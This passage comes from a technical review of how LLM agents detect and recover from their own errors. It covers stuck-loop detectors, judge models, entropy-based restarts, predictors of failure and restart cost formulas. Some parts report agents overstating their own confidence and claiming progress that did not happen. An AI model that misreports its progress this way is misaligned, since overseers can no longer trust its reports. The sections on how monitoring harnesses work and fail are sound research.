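Tsui also examined the activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, in two small models. Tsui averaged the difference in activations between the two placements to find a direction associated with whose turn the error was in. Shifting the activations along this direction, towards the pattern for a user's message, generally made the models correct more of their own errors, even on problems Tsui hadn't used to find the direction. "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it seems to work in some other way. These results help explain why a model leaves its own errors uncorrected, but they don't provide an error signal that a harness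 could read.

Tsui found a smaller blind spot with natural errors than with planted ones. When Tsui put mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected into a user's message, models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. They may have missed the rest because they couldn't solve the underlying problems. Neither placement quite matches a conversation, where the error is in a finished assistant message and the model is starting a new one.

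### Confidence and forecasts

A model's stated confidence can be poorly calibrated, or it can fail to discriminate between good and bad work. A model is well calibrated if the tasks it gives an 80% chance of success succeed about 80% of the time. It discriminates well if it gives higher chances to the tasks that succeed than to those that fail. Discrimination matters more for deciding when to restart. If a model is always 30 points too confident, the harness can adjust the threshold, but no threshold helps if the model is equally confident about good and bad work.

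Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, had four small models without reasoning state their confidence after every step of a maths problem. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first error in each attempt. At that step, the models' average confidence that they were still on track was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Theron also measured the chance that a model was less confident about a wrong step than about a right one at the same position, counting ties as half. The results ranged from 0.500 to 0.561, where 0.5 is guessing.

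Small models that don't reason are the least likely to monitor themselves well, but stronger models also overestimate their success on longer tasks. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models real software problems and a limit of 70 tool calls. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually solving the problem. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each problem. After submitting their work, only four of the ten models were significantly better at distinguishing the problems they solved from those they failed than they had been after the first call. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were no better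 than the others.

In another of their experiments, models could accept or decline a series of programming jobs, earning a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. The models made roughly rational decisions given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. If the same is true of restarts, a model with realistic estimates would choose sensibly between continuing and starting again. Some models also made better decisions after experiencing failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5, for example, learned to decline about half the jobs, which was the right proportion, although its estimates fell much less than its acceptance rate.

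Models can struggle to judge whether a task succeeded even after the work is finished. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), one Gemini agent reviewing completed tasks estimated that 77% had succeeded, when only 22% had. Asking agents to look for bugs tended to make their estimates more accurate, but they remained overconfident.

In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how such estimates go wrong during a task. Eight models controlled an agent doing household tasks in a simulator, which sometimes made an action fail or undid an earlier result without giving an error message. Unlike most of the forecasts in the software experiment, the models' forecasts of the final outcome became more accurate as the work went on. But their estimates of current progress became more inflated. They often reported progress when nothing had changed, and missed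 cases where earlier progress had been lost. These mistakes then made them more confident without good reason. The assistant in the date example does something similar when it treats a newly broken test as support for its diagnosis. Stated confidence still helped to separate right judgements from wrong ones, so it may be useful for deciding when to check the work, though not for judging whether the work is correct.

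### Can a model judge a framing from inside it?

A bad framing is hard to detect by checking one step at a time, because the steps may follow correctly from a wrong starting point. If the bug really were about time zones, it would be reasonable to convert to universal time, and then to move the conversion when the test still failed. Theron makes the same point about maths, where later steps are often valid deductions from an earlier wrong value. A model can be right to have high confidence in each of those steps even though its answer will be wrong.

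Some models do recover. Yang and colleagues' study of injected thoughts also examined 30 successful recoveries, and in 16 of them the model noticed that its reasoning wasn't about the question it had been asked. This suggests that an assistant should compare its work with the original request, as well as check the work itself. But the comparison only helps if the request contradicts the framing. In the date example, rereading "find out why this test fails" might lead the assistant to list other possible causes, but it would still have to open the carrier's data file to discover that the file is out of date.

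Debugging has an advantage over the early self-correction experiments because a failing test shows the assistant that something is wrong. The assistant still has to recognise that the failure is evidence against the diagnosis, not just against the latest patch.

### The case for a separate reviewer, and against it

One option is to have a second model, or a fresh copy of the same one, judge the work. Tsui suggests this because an error in the model's own answer becomes an external error when another agent reviews it. Morosini and colleagues also separate diagnosis from the assistant, because a misreading may shape the assistant's attempt to diagnose it.

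A reviewer can also be better than the assistant at catching mistakes. Tyen and colleagues trained a small model to find mistakes in four of the five puzzles and tested it on the remaining one. When they repeated this for each puzzle, the small model beat a much larger model with ordinary prompting on four of the five. Von Recum and colleagues had models continue one another's altered reasoning. A model with 32 billion parameters recovered in 97% of cases from reasoning begun by one with 1.5 billion, whereas the small model recovered in only 67% of cases from reasoning begun by the large one. The ability of the model that took over mattered far more than which model had started. This supports using a stronger reviewer, but that isn't possible when the assistant is already the strongest model available.

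A reviewer of equal ability may add little. In the 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, several copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers to school maths problems. After two rounds, which took nine responses, they were right 83.0% of the time. The most common of nine independent answers was right 88.2% of the time, so fresh attempts were more useful than discussion for the same number of responses. Tsui's results on natural errors also suggest that a reviewer may add little, since models missed about nine in ten of these errors even when they came from outside the model. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* found that seeing the assistant's reasoning can also mislead a reviewer.

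False alarms are another cost. Theron inserted a statement of only 10% confidence at the first error, in place of one of 95%, and the models went on to reach the right answer more often, by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. The same statement after a correct step made them abandon good work. Suppose a reviewer's warnings are right a fraction π of the time, each correct warning raises the chance of success by G, and each false one lowers it by L. The average gain is

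πG − (1 − π)L,

so warnings help only if π is greater than L / (G + L). For Llama 3.1 8B, G was 10.2 points and L was 13.0, so at least 56% of warnings had to be right. Across the four models and two sets of instructions, the threshold ranged from 20.5% to 81.4%.

These warnings gave no reason for the doubt. A reviewer that explained the problem might do more good and less harm. The layout of the work may also matter. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models located their errors more precisely when they wrote their reasoning as separate thoughts instead of one continuous text. They could then go back to the last correct thought and try again, which corrected more errors when an outside check told them whether the answer was wrong. If an assistant recorded assumptions such as "this is a time-zone bug" separately, a reviewer could test each one. None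 of these experiments measured whether a reviewer could recognise a bad framing in a conversation with a person and correctly advise starting again.

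## What distinguishes being stuck from making slow progress?

Three failed patches in a row could come from an assistant with the wrong diagnosis, as in the date example, or from one that is narrowing down a hard bug. An assistant is making slow progress if its recent steps have ruled something out or turned up new information. It is stuck if its recent steps have done neither and more steps of the same kind are unlikely to help. A harness can't measure this directly, so developers rely on indirect signs, such as the number of repeated commands or the uncertainty in the model's predictions.

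### Repeated actions

The simplest detectors count identical tool calls. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness that counts consecutive calls with the same tool name and exactly the same arguments. After five identical calls, it adds a reminder to the context. If the calls keep failing, it reminds the model to read the error and then try a different command or reconsider the plan. If they succeed, it reminds the model to move on, since it already has the result. After eight identical failing calls, the harness ends the run. The researchers kept these rules the same while studying other parts of the harness, so their results don't show whether the reminders helped.

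Any different call resets the count. A coding agent in a debugging loop usually edits a file between test runs, so the count never gets past one. This detector would never fire in the date example.

Other harnesses search a window of recent calls. The one in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) compares each call with the last 20 and catches a loop within three repetitions. It can then pause the run and offer to allow the action or stop. Its developers added the rule because limits on total steps were too coarse to catch an agent that kept trying to read a file that didn't exist.

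Agents that operate a computer through its screen need looser rules, because two clicks on one button rarely land on the same point. *CANDID* (2026) checks each proposed action against the last five. Its rule fires on a third click in roughly the same place, a third scroll or wait, or a third attempt to type the same text. It also fires on repeating cycles of two to four actions.

But repetition is often useful. An agent may rerun a test after an edit to find out whether the edit worked. *DeLoop* (2026) counts a step as a repeat only if both the call and its result match an earlier step, because such a step adds no new information. In its example, an agent counting servers on a grid searches for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it found, and gets the same coordinates each time. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) treats an action as repeated only if the agent's situation,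 such as its location and what it is carrying, is also the same.

DeLoop's rule would correctly flag the test run after the second time-zone patch as a repeat, because the patch changed nothing. But test logs often include running times or temporary file names, so the logs of two identical failures may not match exactly.

Some detectors look for similar steps as well as identical ones. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts reasoning as stagnant when two consecutive steps are more than 75% similar, measured by overlap in wording. One model failed mainly in this way, and at one point it repeatedly said it was giving up. Another model, whose main problem was different, made the same call three or more times in a row in 12.4% of its runs.

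Similar wording is only weak evidence of a shared mistake. The three patches in the date example change different functions and files, so they may look different even though they rest on the same diagnosis. Conversely, an agent that correctly renames a function in 30 files will produce 30 nearly identical steps.

### Repeated failures and measures of progress

The results of an agent's actions should be a better sign of whether it is stuck than the actions themselves. *TokenEconomizer* reduces each failing output to its first error line and removes numbers, memory addresses and file paths, so that two instances of the same failure match. The paper looks for repeated failures in 60 runs of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 on real software problems.

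| | Repeated an earlier failure | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Successful runs | 36 | 14 | 50 |

An alarm at the first repeated failure would have caught nine of the ten failed runs, but only 20% of its alarms would have been right. Since 17% of all runs failed, that is barely better than flagging runs at random. Removing numbers from the error can also hide real changes. In the date example, a patch that moved the result from 3 March to 5 March would appear to leave the failure unchanged.

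The length of a run is no more reliable. On one code library in the same study, failed runs averaged 45 turns and successful ones 20, but on another the averages were 36 and 31. TokenEconomizer therefore sets a separate turn budget for each repository (a project's collection of code):

B = 1.25 × the 90th percentile of turns in earlier successful runs.

Going over this budget prompts a closer look but doesn't end the run.

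The number of tests passed is a more direct measure, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) lists it among ways to detect stagnation. It works well when a task has many parts that the agent can finish one by one. In the date example, the number would fall after the first patch, which is a better warning than any count of repeated calls. But a single bug often has a single failing test, so the number stays the same until the fix works. If the assistant opened the carrier's data file and found the data out of date, it would have nearly solved the problem without passing another test.

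*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) describes a detector that uses fixed rules, without a model, to check for a combination of signs of being stuck: repeated failing commands, repeated errors, and repeated reading without an edit. In one run, the agent repeated an earlier call after seven turns without having changed any source code. The harness then prompted it to stop repeating itself and change its approach.

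Lewis tested the detector as part of a package that also shortened old tool results and corrected some predictable command problems. When the context window was small, Qwen3.6, an open model, solved 72 of 169 software problems with the package and 43 without it. The detector fired in only 31 of the runs with the package, while tool results were shortened in 140. When the window was large enough to hold nearly every run in full, the model solved 101 problems with the package and 102 without it. Lewis didn't test the parts separately, but the shortening probably accounts for most of the gain.

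### A second model as judge

After every tool call, TokenEconomizer uses a rule to check for repeated failures, a high density of errors or a run that has gone over its turn budget. If it finds any of these, a judge model decides whether the agent is stuck by reading a digest of the last 24 actions, which lists commands, edited files and errors. The developers instructed the judge to "favor sparing the agent" if there is any sign of progress, and the verdict counts only if the judge's confidence is at least 0.7.

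The first time the judge decides the agent is stuck, the system sends the agent a short message that names the repeated pattern and suggests something materially different, such as another possible cause. If the pattern returns and the judge reaches the same verdict, the system ends the run. Each time the judge finds progress, the system waits longer before asking it again. Whatever the judge decides, the system stops a run that reaches 2.5 times its budget and shows heavy editing, at least six errors and repeated failures.

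The developers tested this part of TokenEconomizer alone on 277 software problems, where it redirected the agent on about one in ten and ended fewer than one run in twenty. Costs fell by 7.1% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.4% with Opus 4.8. The share of problems solved rose from 74.7% to 76.2% with Sonnet but fell from 74.0% to 72.6% with Opus. In one case, Opus had edited the same file 11 times without running a test. After the redirect, it ran the tests and finished in 31 turns, compared with 42 in a run without the system, though a difference between two single runs could be due to chance.

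The digest leaves out the user's request and the contents of files. The judge can detect a loop without them, but not whether the agent is working on the wrong problem. In the date example, it might suggest looking for another cause only because the time-zone patches had kept failing.

Nanda and colleagues gave their judge the whole run, including the user's messages, so it could also detect departures from the request. The judge read the run at fixed intervals while the agent kept working. In a 15-day trial on half of the traffic at Meta, the system reduced failed tool calls, tokens (the word pieces that models read and write) per session, and how often engineers had to step in.

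Nanda and colleagues also report that agents recovered in 91% of the 5,194 runs that received a single intervention. Another model counted a run as recovered if the problem didn't return within 15 steps and the agent made clear progress. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out that this shows local recovery but not whether the agent finished the task. There is also no comparable figure for similar runs without an intervention, and some of the agents would probably have recovered anyway.

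### Restarting when uncertainty rises

The detectors so far use only what an agent does and writes. Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, used the probabilities a model computes as it writes, and restarted the conversation when its uncertainty rose sharply. At each position in a reply, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. ERGO measures how spread out these probabilities are with Shannon entropy:

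H_i = −Σ P_i(v) log P_i(v),

where P_i(v) is the probability of token v at position i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a choice that is 99% certain between two tokens gives 0.06. ERGO averages the entropy over all the tokens in a reply and subtracts the average for the previous reply. If the increase is larger than a fixed threshold, it counts as a spike.

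The researchers set the threshold separately for each model, using about 80 messages from school maths problems. They ranked the changes in entropy between replies and chose a percentile that roughly matched the model's success rate on such problems. GPT-4.1 solved about 90% of them, so its threshold was the 90th percentile, an entropy increase of 0.2. They then used each model's threshold for every task.

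After a spike, ERGO has the model rewrite all the user's messages so far as one clear request. A fresh copy of the model answers that request, and the conversation continues from that exchange. This is a restart with a handoff summary that leaves out everything the assistant wrote, so it can lose useful findings as well as mistakes. The system does this without proposing it to the user.

Khalid and colleagues tested ERGO on five of the six tasks from Laban and colleagues' study, in which the user reveals an instruction piece by piece. The table shows average scores and roughly how often ERGO restarted a conversation.

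| Model | Full instruction | In pieces | In pieces, with ERGO | Restarts per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 51.4 | 75.6 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.6 | 56.2 | 77.2 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.8 | 44.3 | 71.8 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4 | 64.6 | 36.4 | 59.2 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 28.8 | 50.9 | 1.2 |

Khalid and colleagues report an average gain of 56.6% over conversations without ERGO. Performance on a model's best runs rose by 24.7%, and the gap between good and bad runs shrank by 35.3%. But the restarts can't have produced all of this improvement. ERGO restarted at most about 12% of GPT-4o's conversations. Even if every restart had turned a score of 0 into 100, the average would have risen by only about 12 points, yet it rose by 24. The gains for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini are also too large for their numbers of restarts. The scores without ERGO came from the earlier study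 rather than from new runs, so some other difference between the two set-ups probably produced much of the gain.

Their comparison of triggers is more reliable because it doesn't depend on those older scores. With Llama 3.1 8B, they compared restarts after entropy spikes with restarts at random and after every five messages. On the tool-call task, the entropy trigger caused the fewest restarts but raised the score most, by 12.5 points, compared with 4.5 for random restarts and 8.5 for regular ones. On database queries, it raised the score by 40 points, compared with 26 for regular restarts, but it also caused more than twice as many restarts. The timing of a restart seems to matter, although the best evidence is a four-point advantage over regular restarts on one task with a small model.

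The researchers also tested other thresholds. With a threshold of zero, any increase triggered a restart, and the model did no better than at the chosen setting and sometimes did worse. The highest threshold they tried gave consistently smaller gains, probably because ERGO then failed to restart some conversations that had gone wrong.

### Can uncertainty reveal a confident misreading?

ERGO triggers when uncertainty rises, so it may miss a misreading if the model remains confident throughout. In the date example, the assistant could write all three time-zone patches with equally low entropy. The small models in Theron's experiment remained highly confident when they first went wrong. Uncertainty might rise later, when something contradicts the mistake, but a model with strong contextual inertia might write another patch just as confidently. Khalid and colleagues didn't test this by planting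 misreadings.

Token entropy also mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about its wording. It may be high when a model strongly favors one diagnosis but could phrase it in several ways. When two diagnoses are about equally likely, entropy may be high at only one word and low for the several hundred that follow, so the average hardly changes. Another method is to sample several replies and check whether they agree in meaning, which Khalid and colleagues avoided because it takes more computation. This method would also miss the mistake if every reply gave time zones as the cause.

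A model's internal activations may contain other signs of failure. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) trained simple classifiers on these activations to predict early in a run whether an agent would fail. The classifiers consistently beat monitoring based only on the agent's behaviour, and adding behavioural signs didn't improve them. Such a classifier learns from past failures and doesn't depend on the model being uncertain, so it could in principle catch a confident misreading if misreadings leave a recognisable pattern. However, it requires access to the activations, which users of commercial models don't have.

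### Errors that agents fix on their own

A detector can be right about an error and still interrupt an agent that was about to fix it. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied how often agents recover without help. They assembled ReInBench, a dataset of 1,259 recorded runs containing 1,403 errors. In 986 runs, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5 worked in desktop and browser applications. In the other 273, an agent using GPT-5 carried out tasks on websites. Two models marked the errors independently, and three researchers checked every one.

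In one web task, an agent looking for flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It recognised the mistake one step later and reopened the airline's site three steps later. The researchers counted an error as recovered only when the recorded state showed that the agent had removed the problem or found a valid way around it.

Agents recovered from 54.8% of the errors in the desktop tasks and 32.8% of those in the web tasks. The median recovery took two steps in the desktop tasks and three in the web tasks, but the longest took 78 and 48 steps. Agents usually recognised an error within about a step, but the time they took to correct it varied much more. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, they showed no visible sign of having recognised the error. On tasks where all three desktop agents made errors, Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its errors and the older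 Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8%. Today's stronger models may recover more often.

These figures support a short wait before intervening. Out of 100 desktop errors, the agents would fix about 55 by themselves, so only 45 immediate interventions would be necessary. At least half of the recoveries take no more than two steps, so a system that waited two steps would intervene on at most about 73 errors, including the 45 that needed help. The share of necessary interventions would rise from 45% to at least 62%. But the recovery times combine all kinds of error, and an agent that clicks the wrong field gets much quicker feedback than one that misreads a bug report. Two steps may be far too short for an agent to notice that it has misread the problem, though a longer wait gives the mistake more time to affect later work.

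Agents finished the task more often when they recovered from every error. Among the 727 runs with errors, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they recovered from all of them, 18.0% where they recovered from some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. Partial recovery was apparently no better than no recovery, but a run needs at least two errors to count as partial, so those tasks may have been harder. Agents also completed some tasks without recovering from any error, so a system that intervened on every lasting error would interrupt some runs that were going to succeed.

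Duan and colleagues then built ReCoF, which predicts at the moment of an error whether the agent will recover. It uses the task and up to five recent steps, including screenshots. Classifiers trained on past recoveries each make a prediction, and ReCoF combines these with the output of another model. The table shows its results on 238 desktop errors that were not in its training data, alongside each agent's recovery rate in the full dataset.

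| Agent's model | Errors the agent recovered from | Lasting errors ReCoF flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45.6% | 74.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.9% | 64.4% | 72.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.9% | 58.9% | 71.1% |

ReCoF scored 73 to 74% for all three agents on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to predicting recovery and predicting no recovery. This was 1.3 to 11.3 points above the best alternative. But ReCoF missed between a quarter and two-fifths of the lasting errors, and roughly three in ten of its warnings were about errors the agent would have fixed on its own. The researchers never intervened in a run, so they don't know whether a warning or other help would have led the agents to fix the errors ReCoF flagged.

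### The cost of a false alarm

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested interventions and found that accurate predictions of failure weren't enough. They trained a small model to predict failure from an agent's steps. Given one step from a failed run and one from a successful run, it gave the failed run the higher risk about 94% of the time. When the predicted risk passed 60%, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the context.

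On questions that require several facts, the success rate of the agent using MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64.0% to 38.5% even with the best version of the intervention. The agent using Qwen-3-8B lost 2.3 points, and the one using GLM-4.7 stayed the same. On simulated household tasks, where the three agents failed more than 80% of the time, the best intervention for each agent raised success by 0.5 to 2.8 points.

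The researchers explain the difference with three quantities: p is the share of runs that would fail without intervention, r is the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d is the share of otherwise successful runs that it spoils. The change in the success rate is

pr − (1 − p)d,

so intervening helps only if p is greater than d / (r + d). This applies the same reasoning to whole runs as the earlier threshold for a reviewer's warnings. In a pilot on the household tasks, the intervention rescued 12% of failing runs and spoiled 56% of successful ones, which puts the threshold at about 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the intervention was just worthwhile.

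Repeated checking may partly explain why such an accurate predictor spoiled so many good runs. If each check independently has a 2% chance of a false alarm, a successful run has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 checks. *Doomed from the Start* deals with this by limiting the share of successful runs that its whole series of checks can stop. A stricter limit lets more failing runs continue, which can be expensive. Failures made up 17% of TokenEconomizer's 60 runs but 32% of the cost.

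A gentler intervention can do more harm than a stronger one. For MiniMax-M2.1, the warning left the agent's work in place but did slightly more damage on the question-answering tasks than undoing the last action. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running about 50 tasks with and without an intervention before using it, to estimate p, r and d. Developers would need to do the same for restarts, since the researchers tested only warnings and undoing single actions.

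## When is starting again better than carrying on?

After three failed patches in the date example, the assistant can write a fourth or start again from a clean statement of the bug. To start again, someone has to write the statement, the user has to read it, and the assistant has to reopen the same files. This extra work is worthwhile only if a fresh attempt is sufficiently more likely to work than a fourth patch. Computer scientists studied the same choice for search programs in the 1990s, and their formula is a good starting point. It needs a correction for conversations, because the model may be unable to solve the problem even in a new conversation.

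### A formula for when to restart

Let S(i) be the chance that a run is still unsolved after i attempts, so S(0) = 1. Each attempt takes one unit of effort, and setting up a run takes c units. Suppose the assistant abandons each run after k failed attempts and keeps starting new runs until one succeeds.

Every run costs c to set up. The first attempt always happens, the second happens only if the first failed, which has probability S(1), and so on up to attempt k, which happens with probability S(k − 1). The average cost of a run is therefore c + S(0) + ... + S(k − 1). A run succeeds with probability 1 − S(k), so it takes 1/[1 − S(k)] runs on average to get a success, just as it takes six rolls on average to get a six. Multiplying the two gives

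expected cost of success = [c + S(0) + ... + S(k − 1)] / [1 − S(k)].

Suppose the first attempt has a 0.4 chance of success, the second 0.2 if the first failed, and the third 0.1 if both failed. Then S(1) is 0.6, S(2) is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and S(3) is 0.432.

| Restart after | Chance that a run succeeds | Expected cost if c = 0.5 | Expected cost if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure | 40% | 3.75 | 7.50 |
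| 2 failures | 52% | 4.04 | 6.92 |
| 3 failures | 56.8% | 4.54 | 7.18 |

It is best to restart after one failure when setting up a run takes as much work as half an attempt, and after two failures when setup takes as much work as two attempts.

Another attempt in the same run lowers the expected cost only if its chance of success is greater than 1 divided by the current expected cost. With c = 0.5, that threshold is 1/3.75, or 27%, so the second attempt, with a 20% chance, is not worth making. With c = 2, the threshold is 13%, so the second attempt is worth making but the third is not. Restarting can lower the expected cost only if attempts become less likely to succeed as a run goes on. If every attempt had the same chance of success, restarting would only add setup costs.

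### Where the idea comes from

With c = 0, this is the formula of Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993), in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms*. They studied programs that make random choices and always reach a right answer, but take an unpredictable time. If the distribution of running times is known, the best policy is to stop every run after the same fixed time and start again. For an unknown distribution, they proposed runs of length 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and proved that this schedule is slower than the best policy by at most a logarithmic factor.

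Restarts help most when a few runs take an extremely long time. Gomes, Selman and Crato (1997), in *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search*, found that the running times of some search programs have heavy tails, meaning that the chance of a program still running falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Random restarts effectively removed these tails. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) explains that several bad choices in a row can leave a program in a state that is hard to escape. A bad framing leaves a conversation in a similar state.

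Restarts don't help every search. *Counting-Based Search* (2014) points out that runs have to differ for restarts to help, and it found one class of problems on which restarts worsened every method it tested. Language models need this variation too. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, found that a model set to always choose the most likely word wrote the same program each time it received the same prompt.

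### What is different about a conversation

The formula assumes that a new run has the same chance of success as the first. That is reasonable for a search program working on one problem, because every run makes new random choices. But an assistant's developers would have to estimate the chances from many different tasks, and a failure is evidence that the current task is one of the hard ones.

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving 57% of tasks at each attempt, and can't solve the rest. Its success rates on the first three attempts would be 40%, 20% and 7.5%, almost the same as in the worked example. The rates fall even though no conversation is getting worse, because solved tasks drop out and leave a larger share of impossible ones. After one failure, a fresh start would have the same 20% chance as carrying on, so the effort of setting one up would be wasted.

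In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini tried to fix 75 real bugs from Python projects, six times each, and succeeded in 60% of attempts. After each failure, the researchers restored the original code and repeated the original prompt, and the new attempt succeeded only 30% of the time. For the larger GPT-5.4, the figures were 81% and 44%.

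The relevant number is therefore f, the chance that a fresh attempt will succeed given that this conversation has already failed. As a rough rule, restarting is better when the next attempt in the old conversation has a chance below

f / (1 + c).

If a failure halves the chance that a fresh start succeeds, as it did for GPT-5.4 mini, f in the worked example is 0.2 instead of 0.4. With c = 0.5, the threshold falls from 27% to 13%. The second attempt's 20% chance of success is now above the threshold, so the assistant should try once more before restarting, which reverses the earlier answer.

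*Restart Policies with Dependence among Runs* (Ruan, Horvitz and Kautz, 2002) shows how to compute a good restart policy for search programs when one run's result gives information about the next. Their *Hardness-Aware Restart Policies* describes a policy that also updates its estimate of a problem's difficulty while the program works on it. An assistant would need a similar policy, based on its record with comparable tasks.

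Other assumptions fail too. Later attempts take more computation because the context grows, and the user becomes less patient. Unlike a search program, which can check its own answer, an assistant may need the user to say whether the result is right. Users also don't allow unlimited attempts. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) notes that the 1993 result concerns expected running time and doesn't guarantee that cutting runs short will produce more successes within a fixed budget.

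### How quickly debugging stops working

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured how quickly repeated debugging loses its effect. They gave 18 models the short Python problems in HumanEval, an early coding benchmark, and allowed up to five repairs after the first attempt. They then fitted an exponential curve to the effectiveness of each attempt:

E(t) = E_0 e^(−λt),

where E_0 is the success rate of the first attempt and λ is the rate of decay. Effectiveness halves every ln(2)/λ attempts, which was about 0.6 attempts for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.5 for Qwen2.5-Coder. Most models lost 60 to 80% of their debugging effectiveness within two or three attempts. The curve fitted 14 models well and three poorly. The remaining model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved nearly everything at once, leaving too little data for a curve.

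The researchers then tested fresh starts on nine of the models. When the curve predicted that effectiveness had fallen by 50% or 80%, they started again with only the original problem, keeping the total number of attempts at six.

| Model | No restart | Restart at 50% decay | Restart at 80% decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Instruct | 54.3% | 62.8% | 57.3% |
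| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1% | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3% | 93.9% | 96.3% |
| Devstral 24B | 94.5% | 93.9% | 95.1% |
| Average of all nine | 81.2% | 85.2% | 84.7% |

Fresh starts raised the score in 16 of the 18 comparisons and lowered it by a single problem in each of the other two. This is good evidence that some of the failed conversations were worth restarting. It is weaker evidence that the decay curve is a good way to choose when to restart, because the researchers didn't compare it with restarting at random or after a fixed number of failures. A percentage threshold also doesn't account for the effort of setting up a fresh attempt or the chance that it will work.

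Later studies have reproduced the decay. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) tested seven models on HumanEval with up to four repairs. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports the same kind of figures for a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on different tasks. The table shows the percentage of remaining problems solved at each attempt, which for Arimbur is calculated from the reported counts.

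| Model | First attempt | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40% | 5% | 2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 19% | 9% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | 39% | 12% | 20% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 36% | 21% | 23% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 68% | 0% | 14% | 0% |

The later percentages for the stronger models come from very few problems; Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had only seven left after the first repair. Even so, a first repair is clearly worth trying with most of these models, but a fourth rarely is.

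*Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) allowed ten repairs and included two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. Most of the gains in code generation, test writing and translation between programming languages came in the first three or four repairs. How the tool ran its tests and reported errors had more effect than the choice of model on how the gains declined, so a repair limit that suits one tool may not suit another. *DebugRepair* (2026) combines repairs with restarts, running six sessions of four rounds each. It also found that adding more repairs or restarts eventually brought little improvement.

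### Is the old attempt to blame?

These declines don't show how much is due to the old conversation and how much to the harder tasks being left until last. To separate the two, researchers have to continue and restart from the same failures. Verma did this with three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 378 short Python tasks, allowing up to eight retries. Some retries used only the original prompt. Others added the failed program and either a notice that it was wrong, the test results, or the test results and a request to diagnose the fault first.

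The smallest model solved 74.9% of the tasks when it retried from the original prompt, but 68.8% when the prompt included its failed program in any of the three forms. The 3-billion-parameter model solved 77.8% from the original prompt and 70.9 to 74.3% with the failed program included. The 7-billion-parameter model did about equally well either way. When a failed program was in the prompt, a third to two-thirds of the retries were almost identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2 to 14% without it. Including the test results didn't measurably improve on just telling the model that its program had failed.

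The penalty was smaller for models with better first attempts, presumably because their failed programs were closer to being right. Arimbur's results fit this pattern. Llama 3.1 8B solved 79.9% of HumanEval with five independent samples and 76.8% with repairs, while Llama 3.3 70B solved 90.9% with samples and 93.3% with repairs. For the larger model, repairs also used less than half as many tokens. The comparison is imperfect because the models varied their word choice when sampling but always chose the most likely words when repairing.

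For short programs, a capable model may gain as much from an error message as from a fresh start. The joined-message experiment suggested that a restart can help more in longer conversations. On longer agent tasks, *Repair or Resample?* (2026) compared ways of retrying 536 failed runs by teams of agents. Neither asking the agents to reflect nor adding a critic was consistently better than running the whole task again.

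### Large tasks and near misses

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested blank restarts during real software tasks. They trained a small model to predict failure and used it to stop runs by an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B. At the more aggressive of two settings, it stopped 38.8% of runs, and 58.8% of those would have failed.

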